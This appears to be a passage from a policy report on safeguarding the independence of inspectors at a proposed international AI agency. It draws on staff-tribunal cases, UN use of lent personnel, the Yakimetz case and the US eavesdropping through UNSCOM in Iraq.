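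The victory was narrower than it looks, because the International Court of Justice did not answer UNESCO's question about whether the tribunal could judge how the Director-General should deal with a member state's policies. UNESCO could challenge the tribunal only over its jurisdiction or a fundamental fault in its procedure. The Director-General also did not lose his post over the affair. A British member of parliament, Mr Warbey, asked the education minister to have Britain's representative at UNESCO request the Director-General's resignation, but the minister replied only "No", according to Hansard (1955).

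An IAEA inspector in Duberg's position might have a weaker case than he did. The court accepted that he had an arguable claim to a new contract, partly because UN bodies had often treated people on fixed terms as entitled to be considered for further work, and partly because of the Director-General's announcement. The IAEA's 1975 regulations, however, rule out any "expectation of, or right to" renewal. An AI agency that relied on short contracts would need to give written reasons whenever it refused to renew one, and let a tribunal review them. Otherwise a government could remove an inspector by privately asking the agency not to renew her contract.

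### The removal of José Bustani

The head of an agency can be more exposed than the staff to pressure from member states. José Bustani, a Brazilian, had led the OPCW since 1997. In May 2000 its member states renewed his appointment by acclamation, a year early, for a term ending in May 2005. In February 2002 the US representative criticised his management and asked him to resign, but he stayed in office.

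The United States, a major contributor to the OPCW's budget, then put a no-confidence motion to the Executive Council. The motion fell short of the two-thirds it needed, with 17 members in favour, five against and 18 abstaining. The member states held a special session at American request, and on 22 April they dismissed Bustani with immediate effect by 48 votes to 7. Another 43 states abstained, so slightly fewer than half of the states that voted or abstained supported his removal.

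Bustani complained to the ILO Administrative Tribunal. The OPCW replied that its head was not a member of staff and that the decision was political, so the tribunal had no power to review it. The tribunal rejected both arguments. The Chemical Weapons Convention places the Director-General under the same ban on external instructions as his inspectors, and the tribunal took this as a sign that he was an international civil servant like them. It held that a decision to end an international civil servant's appointment early was administrative, even if the motives were political.

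The United States had accused Bustani of poor financial management, a lack of transparency and damage to staff morale. He alleged that the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if he remained. The tribunal did not rule on his management. It found that the member states had acted at the "insistent request" of the United States, had given extremely vague reasons and had offered him no procedural guarantees. It reasoned that officials would be vulnerable to pressure and political change if members could dismiss a head whenever they liked. It said grave misconduct might justify early dismissal, but only after the person had defended himself before an independent and impartial body.

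In July 2003 the tribunal set the dismissal aside and ordered the OPCW to pay Bustani's salary up to May 2005, less what he had received on leaving, plus €50,000 for moral injury and €5,000 in costs. He had not asked for his job back. Because the money came from the OPCW, the states that had voted to keep him helped pay it. The tribunal ordered nothing from the United States, which was not a party to the case.

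A drawback of the judgment is that its exception for grave misconduct would not help members deal with a head who is honest but bad at the job. A four-year term limits the damage, since members can decline to renew it. For an inspectorate the drawback seems acceptable, because any country that has just received an unwelcome report can accuse the head of bad management. An AI agency's statute could name the grounds for dismissal and have an independent panel hear the case while the head stays in office. It could also fix members' contributions by formula, although that would not stop a government from refusing to pay.

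### What tribunals can do for staff

International organisations generally have immunity from national courts, so their staff usually take disputes to administrative tribunals instead. These tribunals can annul a decision, award money or order an organisation to reinstate someone. They can also go beyond the words of a contract. Thévenot-Werner (2026), in *Report on General Principles as applied by International Administrative Tribunals*, argues that tribunals have at least an implicit power to apply general principles that bind international organisations. The ILO tribunal relied partly on such principles in Bustani's case.

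But their remedies come late. Bustani waited almost fifteen months for a judgment, and the OPCW had replaced him long before then. Union Syndicale's *ILO Tribunal*, a critical account from a staff union, says that the ILO tribunal does not order interim relief, which would keep someone in post until it rules, and cannot enforce its judgments.

In December 2017 the tribunal ordered the European Patent Office to reinstate an appeals judge, as Standeford reported in *International Labour Organization Orders Reinstatement Of EPO Appeals Judge* (2017). A reader's comment below the article, citing a message from the office's staff union, alleged that security staff turned the judge away when he returned to work. The comment is weak evidence, but if the allegation was true, the tribunal had no officers it could send to enforce its order.

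Tribunals also give an agency some control over its own staff, because a firing that has survived independent review is harder to portray as a political purge. The IAEA's Director General can end a permanent appointment if someone's conduct falls short of the Statute's standard of integrity, but only after a special advisory board has considered the matter. Less serious breaches bring lighter penalties. A United Nations study of Article 100 describes a case from the 1980s in which the Secretary-General issued a written censure to a UN official who had given colleagues an early version of a government's proposal without telling them where it came from. The official contested the censure.

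### Why no court compels a member state

An inspector whose own government threatens her career has no court in which to sue it for breaking the member undertaking. Staff tribunals hear employees' complaints against the organisation they work for. Only states can be parties to a case at the International Court of Justice, so neither the inspector nor the agency could bring one there. Another member state might try, but it would have to confront a powerful government on behalf of someone it does not employ.

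Several states have also limited what the court can hear. When Burkina Faso accepted the IAEA's agreement on privileges and immunities in March 2025, it required separate consent for each dispute under the agreement. It also excluded its own citizens from the agreement's protections while they are in Burkina Faso, and Chile has a similar exclusion for Chileans who serve there as IAEA officials, as the IAEA's list of reservations shows. Immunity exists partly to protect officials in conflict with their own country, so these exclusions remove it where they may need it most. An AI agency should refuse such reservations, because they could let a government prosecute one of its own citizens for what she reported about a laboratory at home.

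Governments can pressure staff without instructing them. *The international civil service* (Tavadian, 2024) lists refusing immigration papers, declaring officials unwelcome and trying to tax them. In the 1980s the Secretary-General reported that respect for officials' immunities was deteriorating, and that states were arresting and detaining UN staff. The General Assembly responded by repeatedly calling on him to act personally to protect them, according to the United Nations study. In practice the undertaking depended on his powers of persuasion.

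The one formal sanction available to the IAEA's members is to suspend a member's rights and privileges by a two-thirds vote of the General Conference. An AI agency could hardly use this sanction against the United States or China, because a suspended government would have little reason to keep letting inspectors into its data centres.

An easier option would be for the agency to require staff to report every attempt by a government or company to influence their work, and to have the Director General publish the reports each year with the names of those responsible. Some governments would switch to hints too vague to report. Others might decide that pressuring staff was not worth the embarrassment. An inspector who reported pressure would also have a dated record to show a tribunal if the agency later declined to renew her contract.

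## Can someone on loan from a government or company be independent?

An inspector on loan from a government or company can take the same oath as her colleagues and still have another employer. That employer may pay her, recall her early or decide what job she returns to. The terms of the loan determine how much of this power it keeps.

### Four kinds of arrangement

The legal definition of secondment includes the right to return to the old job. Knox (1991), in *Qiu v. Secretary-General of the United Nations*, takes this definition from a 1964 judgment of the UN's administrative tribunal. During the secondment, the international organisation normally employs and pays the seconded employee, so its staff rules apply to her as they do to everyone else.

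A cost-free expert works for the organisation while someone else pays their salary. The UN calls such people gratis personnel and sorts them into two types. Type I covers established schemes such as internships and posts for young "associate experts" sponsored by their governments. Type II covers nearly everyone else, who in the 1990s were mostly military officers, along with investigators and lawyers.

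EU institutions and agencies take seconded national experts, who despite the name are closer to cost-free experts. The home employer, usually a ministry or other public body, keeps paying their salary, while the EU body adds a living allowance and directs their work.

An agency pays a consultant a fee for a defined piece of work. The UN Secretariat used 11,120 consultants in 2022 and 2023, the equivalent of 6,737 full-time staff, according to the United Nations' *Composition of the Secretariat* (2025). A consultant isn't on loan from a government or company, but she may be on leave from a company or have one as a client, and the agency may never find out if it doesn't ask.

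| Arrangement | Who pays | Who directs the work | Who can end it early | Who decides on promotion at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secondment under an agency contract | Agency | Agency | Agency; lender only if the terms allow it | Lender |
| Cost-free expert | Lender | Agency day to day, but the lender is still the employer | Either | Lender |
| National expert at an EU body | Lender, plus an EU allowance | EU body | Either, normally with notice | Lender |
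| Consultant | Agency | Agency, within the contract | Agency or consultant | Nobody, unless she has kept another job |

These are the usual terms, and a particular agreement can change most of them. It can't remove the home employer's control over promotion, because as long as the expert has a job to return to, that employer decides how good the job is.

An AI agency would also have to decide whether companies may lend it staff at all. A UN manual, *gratis personnel type ii*, allows "a Government or other entity", which could include a company, to provide type II personnel free of charge. But Pakistan's delegate told the General Assembly's budget committee in 1999 that a resolution from the previous year had invited only member states to provide such personnel (United Nations, 1999).

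### How the UN came to rely on lent staff

By 31 October 1996, the UN had 442 people on loan, not counting interns and the other traditional schemes. The peacekeeping department had 141, nearly all military officers. Another 112 worked for UNSCOM, the commission inspecting Iraq, 87 worked for the international criminal tribunals for Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia, and most of the rest worked in humanitarian affairs. The Secretary-General explained that managers looked for free help because the UN's tasks were growing while its budget was not. According to a March 1997 press release summarising his report, some activities could no longer go ahead without people on loan (United Nations, 1997).

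The same report described how little control the UN had over the people on loan. Most were still employed by their governments. Article 100 of the UN Charter, which bans external instructions, did not apply to them as it did to staff, and they were not accountable to the Secretary-General. Many had signed undertakings that set out similar duties, but some had no individual agreement with the UN. The UN also accepted most government nominees without doing its own checks on their backgrounds or qualifications.

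Developing countries complained about the number of officers on loan to peacekeeping planning as early as March 1996, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Continues Discussing Support Account for Peace-keeping Operations* (1996). In a debate a year later, they attacked the whole system of lending staff (United Nations, 1997). Pakistan's delegate said that 125 of the 143 military officers in the peacekeeping department were on loan, and that a few member states were therefore in effect running parts of it.

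Tanzania's delegate, speaking for China and the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, pointed out that only a state able to support an officer in New York could lend one. About 80 per cent of staff on loan came from developed countries. Of the 63 people on loan to the criminal tribunals, only one came from the group's 132 members. He also objected that some people on loan were representing the Secretary-General in talks with governments, and that the UN favoured people on loan when filling permanent jobs.

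The developing countries' best argument, made by Tanzania and Pakistan, was that some of the states that wanted a smaller UN budget, or had not paid their dues, were happy to lend staff. A state that withholds its dues and then lends an officer for free gets to choose who does the work its dues should have paid for. An AI agency could face the same problem if a large member kept the agency's budget too small to hire testers and then offered some of its own.

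Cuba's delegate went further and said that some states wanted to "infiltrate the Secretariat" and obtain sensitive information. The UN's summary of her speech mentions no specific case, but later revelations about UNSCOM made her suspicion seem more plausible.

Staff on loan were also expensive for the UN. Governments paid about $12.5 million a year in salaries for the 124 officers at the peacekeeping department's headquarters, and the UN spent about a third of that amount on their offices, computers, travel and other support. It charged the lending governments 13 per cent to cover such costs, but some refused to pay.

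### Resolution 51/243 and its results

On 15 September 1997 the General Assembly adopted resolution 51/243, under which the Secretary-General could no longer accept new type II personnel to save money. He could accept them only for a very specialised function that nobody in the UN had the expertise to perform, or for urgent help with a new or expanded task. In the first case, the Assembly had to approve a budget beforehand and the loan had to be for a limited and specified period. In the second, the help could last until the Assembly decided how to fund the task.

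The resolution also required people on loan to have the same duties as staff, including those in Article 100, and required the UN to choose them openly and from as many countries as possible, according to the text the budget committee approved (United Nations, 1997). The Secretary-General had to phase out everyone who didn't fit either exception and report on the numbers every quarter.

| Date | Type II personnel |
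|---|---|
| 30 September 1997 | 295 |
| 1 November 1997 | 204 |
| 30 June 1998 | 182 |
| 30 September 1998 | 134 |
| 31 December 1998 | 94 |
| 28 February 1999 | 1 |

The last of the United Nations' gratis personnel was working on a trial at the Yugoslavia tribunal. The number of gratis personnel did fall, but by less than it appears. Half of the drop between September 1997 and September 1998 was in the humanitarian office, which went from 84 people to 2. Most of that office's drop was probably a change in counting, because the United Nations' *Phasing out the use of gratis personnel in the Secretariat* (1997) left out 80 members of a disaster assessment team on the ground that they worked only when needed.

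These figures never included UNSCOM's lent staff, because the UN counted them as type I. Their number fell from 109 to 18 over the same year, according to the United Nations' *Gratis personnel provided by Governments and other entities* (1998). That report also added people whom the UN's Nairobi office had previously failed to report. In the Group of 77's *G-77 seeks to phase out "gratis personnel" as soon as possible*, a delegate complained, "We are given different figures at different times." An AI agency that limits the number of staff on loan should therefore count everyone who works for it and has another employer, whatever their contract is called.

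The peacekeeping department kept using serving officers. The General Assembly approved 55 new posts for it, 48 of which replaced staff on loan. Of those 48, 30 were for civilians and 18 were for military or police officers on secondment. A seconded officer might have the same background as a loaned one and the same job to return to, but the UN now paid him and could hold him to its staff rules.

A separate resolution of April 1997 barred people on loan from taking UN jobs for six months after their loans ended, to stop governments from using loans to get their people into permanent posts. The Secretary-General waived the rule for 17 investigators and lawyers at the Yugoslavia tribunal, where the number of detainees had suddenly risen and they knew the cases better than anyone else. By late November 1998, 12 of them had accepted jobs. The Assembly's advisory committee on budgets objected that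 he should have asked first, and Japan said his reasons were not credible enough. But by then the tribunal had little choice, because it had let people on loan become the only experts on its cases. Pairing each of them with a permanent colleague from the start would have made the rule easier to follow.

### Lent staff today

The UN is borrowing more people again. It had almost three times as many type II personnel in 2022 and 2023 as in the previous two years, mainly because it wanted specialists in fields such as heavy equipment and improvised explosive devices. The old complaint about rich countries is somewhat weaker now that type II personnel come from 86 countries. The number of governments and other bodies lending type II personnel or technical cooperation experts has risen from 19 to 57, although Japan, Norway, Canada and Australia together provide a third of these people.

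Technical agencies also borrow staff. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air transport, had 70 gratis personnel at the end of 2024, alongside 652 staff and 187 consultants or contractors (ICAO, 2025). At the IAEA, member states supply cost-free experts largely through national support programmes for its safeguards department, which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Their work includes developing equipment, analysing information and training inspectors.

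A limit on lent staff should apply to each team as well as to the whole agency, because a team can depend heavily on lent people even when they are a small share of all staff. The IAEA has some 2,560 employees from over 125 countries, according to NTI's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Secretariat*. Ten lent experts would be a tiny share of its staff, yet they could be the only people there who fully understand a new detector. An AI agency with fifty employees would notice ten lent people, but it could easily overlook that four of them made up its entire biosecurity team. UN figures from September 1998 show similar differences between offices. Across the six offices that still had type II personnel, there was about one lent person for every 15 staff. In peacekeeping there was one for every three, and 100 lent people worked alongside 116 professional staff.

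### The Yakimetz case

Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet citizen, joined the UN's Russian translation service in December 1977 on a five-year contract. The UN had offered him the job as a secondment from the Soviet government, but his letter of appointment didn't mention a secondment. He later moved to a planning department. In December 1982 the UN extended his contract by a year, and this time the letter described him as on secondment.

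According to the International Court of Justice's *Application for Review of Judgement No. 333* (1987), there was evidence that the Soviet authorities had already picked his replacement and wanted him to train that person. Someone suggested that he go to Moscow for this, but the UN refused him leave. On 9 February 1983 he applied for asylum in the United States, and the next day he resigned from all his Soviet government positions. He told the Secretary-General that he wanted to stay in his UN job.

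The UN put Yakimetz on paid leave and barred him from its buildings, then promoted him in June. In early November the head of his office praised his work and said he would recommend another extension. Two weeks later, on instructions from the Secretary-General's office, the UN told Yakimetz it would not extend his contract.

The dispute was about whether the UN needed Soviet consent to keep him. The UN's personnel chief wrote that he could not expect renewal "without the involvement of all the parties originally concerned". An aide to the Secretary-General told the New York Times that Soviet consent was essential and "the Soviets refused". Another senior official then wrote to the newspaper that anyone on loan from any country goes home unless the lending government agrees otherwise.

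Yakimetz replied that he had never legally been on secondment. He argued that once he had resigned from his government's service, the UN had no right to ask that government what to do with him, because that would be seeking external instructions. He also relied on a General Assembly resolution that promised staff with five years of good service "every reasonable consideration" for a permanent career.

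The UN's administrative tribunal rejected Yakimetz's case in June 1984. A UN committee then asked the International Court of Justice whether the tribunal had failed to do its job by not answering whether the UN could legally keep employing him, and whether it had made an error about the Charter. In May 1987 the court answered no to both. In its opinion, *Application for Review of Judgment No. 333*, the court found that the tribunal had established that Yakimetz received reasonable consideration and, by implication, that the Secretary-General had not misunderstood what secondment meant.

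So the court left open whether a government may veto the further employment of someone it has lent. It only declined to overturn a judgment that had avoided the question. Three of the fourteen judges dissented (International Court of Justice, *Reading of the Advisory Opinion*, 1987). One judge, in an individual opinion, called the tribunal's judgment "spangled with error" (International Court of Justice, 1987). Knox, who worked at the US State Department, thought the court's opinion was poorly reasoned.

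If the Secretary-General's aide described the decision correctly, the UN acted as if the Soviet Union had a legal veto. Everyone else on loan from a government could conclude that if they upset that government, they might lose both their UN job and their job at home.

A later case went better for the staff. In 1984 the UN hired three Chinese interpreters, Rong Qiu, Kefu Zhou and Jiping Yao, on five-year contracts that described them as on secondment from the Chinese government. In 1989 their department recommended them for posts that could lead to permanent careers. One reason against keeping them, according to Knox, was that it might disrupt the regular return of interpreters to China and so harm the training programme in Beijing, the UN's only source of new ones. All three eventually received career appointments.

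An AI company could put the same kind of pressure on an agency without making a threat. If three companies supply most of the agency's experts, its managers will hesitate to hire someone whom one of those companies wants back. The agency could state in every loan agreement that the expert may apply for any of its posts when the loan ends, without the lender's consent. Some companies would then lend fewer people. The agency would also have to do without the UN's six-month bar, or at least exempt people who cut their ties with the lender, because the bar leaves people without work when they have fallen out with their employer.

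### Speed, current skills and money

Supporters of loans argued in 1997 that the UN could not do some of its work without them. The American delegate said that if the UN had used its regular appointment process, "these posts never would have been filled in time". The Dutch delegate, speaking for the EU, said that the prosecutors at the criminal tribunals could not have achieved their results without the lawyers and investigators that governments had lent. A new AI agency would have a similar problem in its first months, because companies would be releasing models before it had hired anyone to test them.

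The UN's later experience weakens this argument. According to the United Nations (1998), the head of peacekeeping planned in April 1998 to open 106 posts to normal recruitment, and the United States warned against moving too fast. By the end of February 1999, 21 of the 30 new civilian staff and 14 of the 18 officers had started work. Japan's delegate was struck that the UN had filled so many posts in a few months and asked why it couldn't always do so. Loans may be the quickest way to start an agency, but slow hiring is a poor reason to keep them for years. Of the 134 type II personnel still at the UN in September 1998, 55 had been there for two years or more.

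A better reason to take staff on loan is that a steady supply of them, each staying two years, would keep the agency's knowledge of AI current. Short agency contracts would do this too, but a researcher is more likely to come for two years if she can return to her old job.

Loans also help an agency that cannot afford the people it needs. In 1996, the salaries of the officers lent to the UN came to about $100,000 each, which the UN didn't have to pay. Pakistan's delegate suggested that states pay into trust funds instead, so that the Secretary-General could recruit staff in the normal way. The UN would still get the money, but the staff would not be tied to a lender. However, the UN already had a fund through which rich states could sponsor officers from developing countries, and by October 1996 only two governments had used it, sponsoring four people in total. States seem much more willing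 to pay for their own people than for someone else's. An AI agency could address this by making contributions to such a fund compulsory, for example by charging each company a fee when the agency tests its models.

### A researcher on loan from an AI company

Suppose company A lends a safety researcher to the agency for two years. The agency's normal salary for her post is $200,000 a year, and A adds $300,000 to match her old salary. She also has shares in A worth $1 million, which she receives in instalments over the two years as long as she remains A's employee. The agency assigns her to test a model made by B, A's main rival, in her first year and A's own model in her second.

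Suppose an employee on a two-year loan from company A owns shares in A, and the agency has her evaluate A's competitor B in the first year and A itself in the second. In the first year, a harsh report on B would help A and raise the value of her shares. She would also see how B trains its models, a year before she returns to A. In the second year, a harsh report on A would lower the value of her shares and annoy the people who will decide on her next job. She would also know which tests the agency plans to run, so a hint to an old colleague would let A train its model to pass them.

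If someone on loan is a cost-free expert, her home employer pays her whole salary and can recall her the week before her report is due. The EU's arrangement for national experts would be a little better, because her employer would have to give notice and a written agreement would put her work under the agency's direction alone. Her pay and prospects would still depend on her employer, though.

A would still provide $800,000 of the $1 million she receives each year on secondment, through the top-up and the shares, although having a contract with the agency makes a secondment look much safer. If the agency banned the top-up, A's portion of her income would fall only from 80 to 71 per cent, because the shares are worth $500,000 a year. Agency pay would make her independent only if the vesting stopped too, and many researchers would refuse to give up four-fifths of their income.

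If she kept her job at A while working as a consultant, she would have all the conflicts of a cost-free expert and would also receive a fee on top of her salary. If she resigned from A and sold her shares first, she would no longer be on loan, and A's only influence over her would be her hope of going back.

The agency can add safeguards to any of these arrangements, and each removes a different risk:

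| Safeguard | Risk it removes | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Agency pays the full salary and bans top-ups | A cuts or raises her pay because of her findings | Her shares and her next job at A |
| No right of recall | A withdraws her before an unwelcome report | A punishes her when she returns |
| Exclusion from A's files | She goes easy on A's model | She is too hard on B, or takes B's secrets home |
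| Limit on people per lender | A's staff dominate a team, or the team cannot work without them | Anything she does alone |

Excluding her from A's files has a drawback, because A is the company she knows best. She may know that its engineers keep failed tests in a separate database that a visiting team wouldn't think to ask for. Before the test begins, the agency could have her list the records the team should request, and then take no further part. A would have to release her from her duty of confidentiality to the company for this purpose, and the agency could make that a condition of the loan.

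None of the safeguards in the table stops her from taking B's methods back to A. Her duty of secrecy would continue after the loan, but it would be hard for her or anyone else to separate what she learned at B from what she would have worked out on her own. B would have good reason to object to her before she saw any files.

The surest protection is to keep people on loan from AI companies away from every company's confidential files. They could still build testing software, train inspectors and try out new methods on models that anyone can download. Permanent staff alone would choose the final questions for each test, so that people on loan could not pass them on. An expert on loan from a government could have somewhat wider access if her state had no leading AI company, but she should not inspect sites in her own country. The agency would still need enough permanent staff to carry out the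 tests themselves, and it should hire them before its first group of lent experts goes home.

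## How did UN inspections in Iraq come to serve American intelligence?

UNSCOM, the UN's inspection commission for Iraq, borrowed most of its inspectors and much of its equipment from governments. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used these loans to eavesdrop on Iraq in two separate operations. One monitored the radio communications of the forces that hid Iraq's weapons and guarded its president, Saddam Hussein. UNSCOM had asked for this operation, but from March 1998 everything it picked up went to Washington, which passed on only part. The other used antennas hidden in UNSCOM's video equipment to intercept army communications, reportedly for three years and without UNSCOM's knowledge.

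### Inspectors and money on loan

The Security Council created UNSCOM in April 1991, after an American-led coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. UNSCOM was to supervise this and help the IAEA do the same for nuclear weapons. Inspections began on 9 June, according to a paper by a former chief inspector (Jacobs 1999, *UNSCOM*). Richard Butler, UNSCOM's second chairman, later said its leaders had thought the job might take as little as a year.

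The UN gave UNSCOM no budget and no permanent inspectors. It relied on contributions, mainly from the United States, until about 1997, when the UN began to set aside money from Iraqi oil sales, according to *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections* (Crossette, 1999). A very small headquarters staff called in experts from more than 40 countries for particular inspections. *The Case of the Spies Without a Country* (Weiner, 1999) reported that more than 7,000 inspectors served over seven years.

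Governments could send UNSCOM whomever they liked, and it had no means of checking them. Its deputy chairman, the American Charles Duelfer, told Crossette that when UNSCOM needed three linguists, it asked a country for three linguists and did not care where they came from. He defended the practice by pointing out that "the Red Cross doesn't have chemical weapons experts". He had a point, because in 1991 most people who could read spy-plane photographs or recognise a disguised weapons plant worked for armed forces and intelligence services.

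Scott Ritter, the inspector at the centre of the later scandal, was one of them. He had been an intelligence officer in the US Marines, and he joined in September 1991 to help set up a unit for analysing information. *CIA Was With UN in Iraq for Years* (Shenon, 1999) reports that the US Defense Department paid him while he worked for the UN. When Ritter wrote a book about UNSCOM, the Pentagon argued that the contract under which it had lent him obliged him to submit the book for review if it contained any information about his UN work, even unclassified information. Ritter and his lawyer replied that the contract had expired and that the Pentagon was trying to intimidate him.

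To protect its information, UNSCOM had inspectors sign a pledge never to reveal what they found to their governments or the public, according to Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who chaired UNSCOM until 1997. Americans were not the only ones who broke it. In *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM* (Scoblic 1999), an interview published after he left office, Ekéus's successor, Richard Butler, said he knew that staff from other countries were passing reports and assessments to their governments, but he refused to name them. In the early years someone, apparently Russian inspectors, also warned Iraq of coming inspections until UNSCOM found the leaks and changed its procedures.

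Nobody outside UNSCOM was well placed to check on any of this. Fred Eckhard, the spokesman for Secretary-General Kofi Annan, told reporters at a United Nations briefing in January 1999 that UNSCOM answered to the Security Council, and that Annan had no operational oversight and knew little about its daily work. The United States, Britain, Russia and France, all permanent members of the Council, lent people to UNSCOM and were therefore supervising how it used them.

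### How concealment led to eavesdropping

The Council's plan assumed that Iraq would declare its weapons and that inspectors would only have to identify, tag and destroy them. Ritter said in Frontline's *What UNSCOM Achieved* that senior Iraqis had decided in April 1991 to hide their entire nuclear and biological programmes. That year, inspectors led by the American David Kay climbed a water tower at a military base and saw trucks leaving by the back gate. Iraqis fired over their heads when they gave chase, but the inspectors' photographs showed that the trucks carried large magnets for enriching uranium. Kay said in Frontline's *Spying on Saddam* (1999) that he doubted he would have found anything without satellite photographs and other outside information.

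In 1992 UNSCOM learned that it could not count on the Security Council to make Iraq admit its inspectors. It had good intelligence that Iraq kept an archive of weapons documents in the agriculture ministry, and its inspectors surrounded the building when the Iraqis refused to let them in. The Council did nothing for days while crowds pelted the inspectors' cars, and the team left after a man tried to stab an inspector through a window. When inspectors finally got in weeks later, the documents were gone. Inspectors who could not rely on getting in needed to know more beforehand about what they would find and where, so weaker political support made UNSCOM more dependent on intelligence.

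Most of that intelligence came from the United States, which lent UNSCOM a U-2 spy plane. American officials also set up a planning cell at the CIA to support inspections. Specialists from the CIA's covert action branch joined some of the teams and drove vehicles, organised supplies and ran communications. Ritter worked closely with their leader, whom he called by the false name "Moe Dobbs". By Ritter's account, Ekéus knew where the specialists came from, but the two men never discussed it.

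Ritter thought the CIA's analysis of the U-2 photographs was inadequate, and from July 1995 he took the film to Israel, with permission from both Ekéus and the US government. Israeli analysts could often tell who worked in a building or what had gone in and out of it. In return, Israel saw American imagery. Some American officials strongly opposed the arrangement, in Ritter's view because they were losing control of what UNSCOM knew. Israel's help made UNSCOM less dependent on the United States, but it also gave Israel a reason to value UNSCOM as a source of intelligence.

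In August 1995 Saddam's son-in-law, General Hussein Kamel, defected to Jordan and revealed how much the inspectors had missed. He had commanded the Special Security Organization, which worked with the Special Republican Guard to hide the weapons. These two forces also protected Saddam and used the same coded radio frequencies for both jobs, so anyone listening for the movement of missile parts would also hear about Saddam's movements. According to *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999), Ekéus saw the problem and told members of the Security Council about it in early 1997. Some governments therefore knew of the risk two years before newspapers reported it.

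### The radio operation

Ritter had the idea of taking scanners into Iraq and asked Israel to provide them. According to *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999), Ekéus approved what UNSCOM called "special collection missions", which began in February 1996. Inspectors used commercial scanners and digital recorders to map the frequencies of the Iraqi security forces and record warnings to weapons sites that a team was on its way, along with orders to hide things. They could not decode or translate the recordings, so UNSCOM had them carried by hand to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States. The results came too late for inspectors to intercept a truck, but they helped explain how the concealment worked.

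Ekéus and Ritter both insisted that UNSCOM was in charge in this period. Ritter said that if his team found anything about Saddam's personal safety, "we would dump it". He may have meant it, but his team could dump only UNSCOM's copy. UNSCOM controlled where its inspectors carried the scanners, but it no longer controlled what others learned from them, because three national intelligence services also had the recordings. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that any of those services had to delete anything.

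In March 1998 the United States took over the operation. People involved have given different reasons for this:

- American officials said that Ekéus and Butler feared for inspectors' lives if Iraqis found the scanners on them.
- British analysts had tired of thousands of hours of Arabic conversation, 99 per cent of it useless, according to Time's *Bugging Saddam* (1999).
- Ritter accused Washington of pressing Britain and Israel to drop out so that it could control the results.

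Ritter was not entirely consistent. He told Vest and Madsen (*A Most Unusual Collection Agency*, 1999) that the British withdrew their people after the Americans refused to explain how they would use the data, which sounds more like a protest than a response to pressure. Inspectors were in real danger, which explains why UNSCOM wanted automatic equipment but not why the United States had to receive everything first.

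Under the new system, automated devices followed only the frequencies that interested the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service. They relayed the signals through a satellite link in a nearby country to NSA headquarters at Fort Meade, Maryland. The NSA decoded and translated the conversations, kept what it wanted and sent UNSCOM partial transcripts, whereas Israel had supplied complete ones. The US government allowed only Butler and Duelfer to see the American transcripts, so UNSCOM's own specialists on concealment could not use them directly.

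Reporters disagreed about who installed the devices. Time reported that Defense Intelligence Agency agents had slipped into Baghdad as members of UNSCOM, while the New York Times wrote of a single CIA spy. Ritter said that the system's operator had to be a foreigner with an American security clearance. In practice this favoured Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, whose eavesdropping services share clearances with the NSA.

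A few weeks after arriving in Baghdad in July 1998, an Australian specialist told Ritter that he was collecting a very large amount of data, that nobody told him whether any of it was useful, and that it looked to him like an intelligence operation outside UNSCOM's purpose. Vest and Madsen inferred that he may in effect have been spying for the United States without meaning to. They had no proof, but his position shows a weakness in the idea that a multinational team is safer than a team from one country, because the members of this team, though foreign, were chosen through one government's clearance system.

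Ritter said that by the time he resigned in August 1998, UNSCOM had not received a single briefing on the results. American officials said they had given Butler and Duelfer everything relevant and had cut off only Ritter, partly because of his marriage to a Russian and partly because of an investigation into whether he had improperly given secrets to Israel. Both accounts may be accurate, since Ritter had lost his access and was in a poor position to know what Butler received. But UNSCOM could not confirm the American account, because it had no independent copy of the recordings.

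Butler denied that he had handed an UNSCOM function to the Americans. He told Scoblic that UNSCOM used less help from intelligence agencies in 1998 than in the two years before, and that he had refused some proposals because they could have compromised its integrity. This does not answer Ritter's complaint, which was about control, because UNSCOM could have run fewer operations in 1998 and still have lost control of the most important one.

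The American government's main defence was that UN resolutions had asked all states to assist UNSCOM, and that anything else it learned was a by-product. Annan's spokesman accepted the first part, saying that UNSCOM's contacts with several governments' intelligence agencies did not damage its neutrality because the Council had called for such help. This defence justifies collecting the signals, but it is a much weaker justification for giving UNSCOM only part of what its own operation produced. One senior intelligence official asked Time about hearing something interesting: "are we supposed to put our fingers in our ears?" No intelligence service could be expected to do that, which is a good reason for an inspectorate not to send its raw recordings to one.

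### The camera operation

UNSCOM had installed more than a hundred remote-controlled video cameras at Iraqi plants that could make both civilian products and weapons. At first someone had to drive out to each site to change the batteries and collect the tapes. UNSCOM wanted to watch the video live, and the United States offered to build radio relays to carry it to Baghdad. American technicians installed the relays in 1996.

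On 2 March 1999 the Washington Post reported that these technicians were intelligence operatives and had hidden antennas in the equipment. The antennas picked up microwave transmissions between Iraqi commanders and their units. At least two other technicians lent by the US government to run the cameras were CIA employees, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, which summarised the Post's story. The Post's reporter, Barton Gellman, later told Frontline that most of what the Americans learned had nothing to do with UNSCOM's mission, and called the equipment a Trojan horse.

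Gellman relied on documents and unnamed government employees. The White House and the State Department would not comment directly, citing the need to protect intelligence. David Leavy, a White House spokesman, said that everything the United States did was meant to support UNSCOM, but would not discuss whether UNSCOM had known about the operation. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reports that Annan, Butler and Ekéus all said they had not known. Ekéus called the operation a "fatal lack of judgment". Butler, more cautiously, said that it would have been wrong if it happened and that he could not know what others had done behind his back. The camera operation remains a detailed and well-sourced allegation that the US government neither confirmed nor convincingly denied.

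| | Radio operation | Camera operation |
|---|---|---|
| Began | February 1996; under US control from March 1998 | 1996 |
| Listened to | Forces that hid weapons and guarded Saddam | Army commanders and their units |
| UNSCOM's knowledge | Ekéus approved it | Annan, Butler and Ekéus denied any |
| Link to UNSCOM's mandate | Finding hidden weapons, though it also picked up other material | Little or none |
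| What UNSCOM received | Transcripts, only partial after March 1998 | Its own camera pictures |
| US response | Officials confirmed it | Officials declined to confirm it |

### What each side said in 1999

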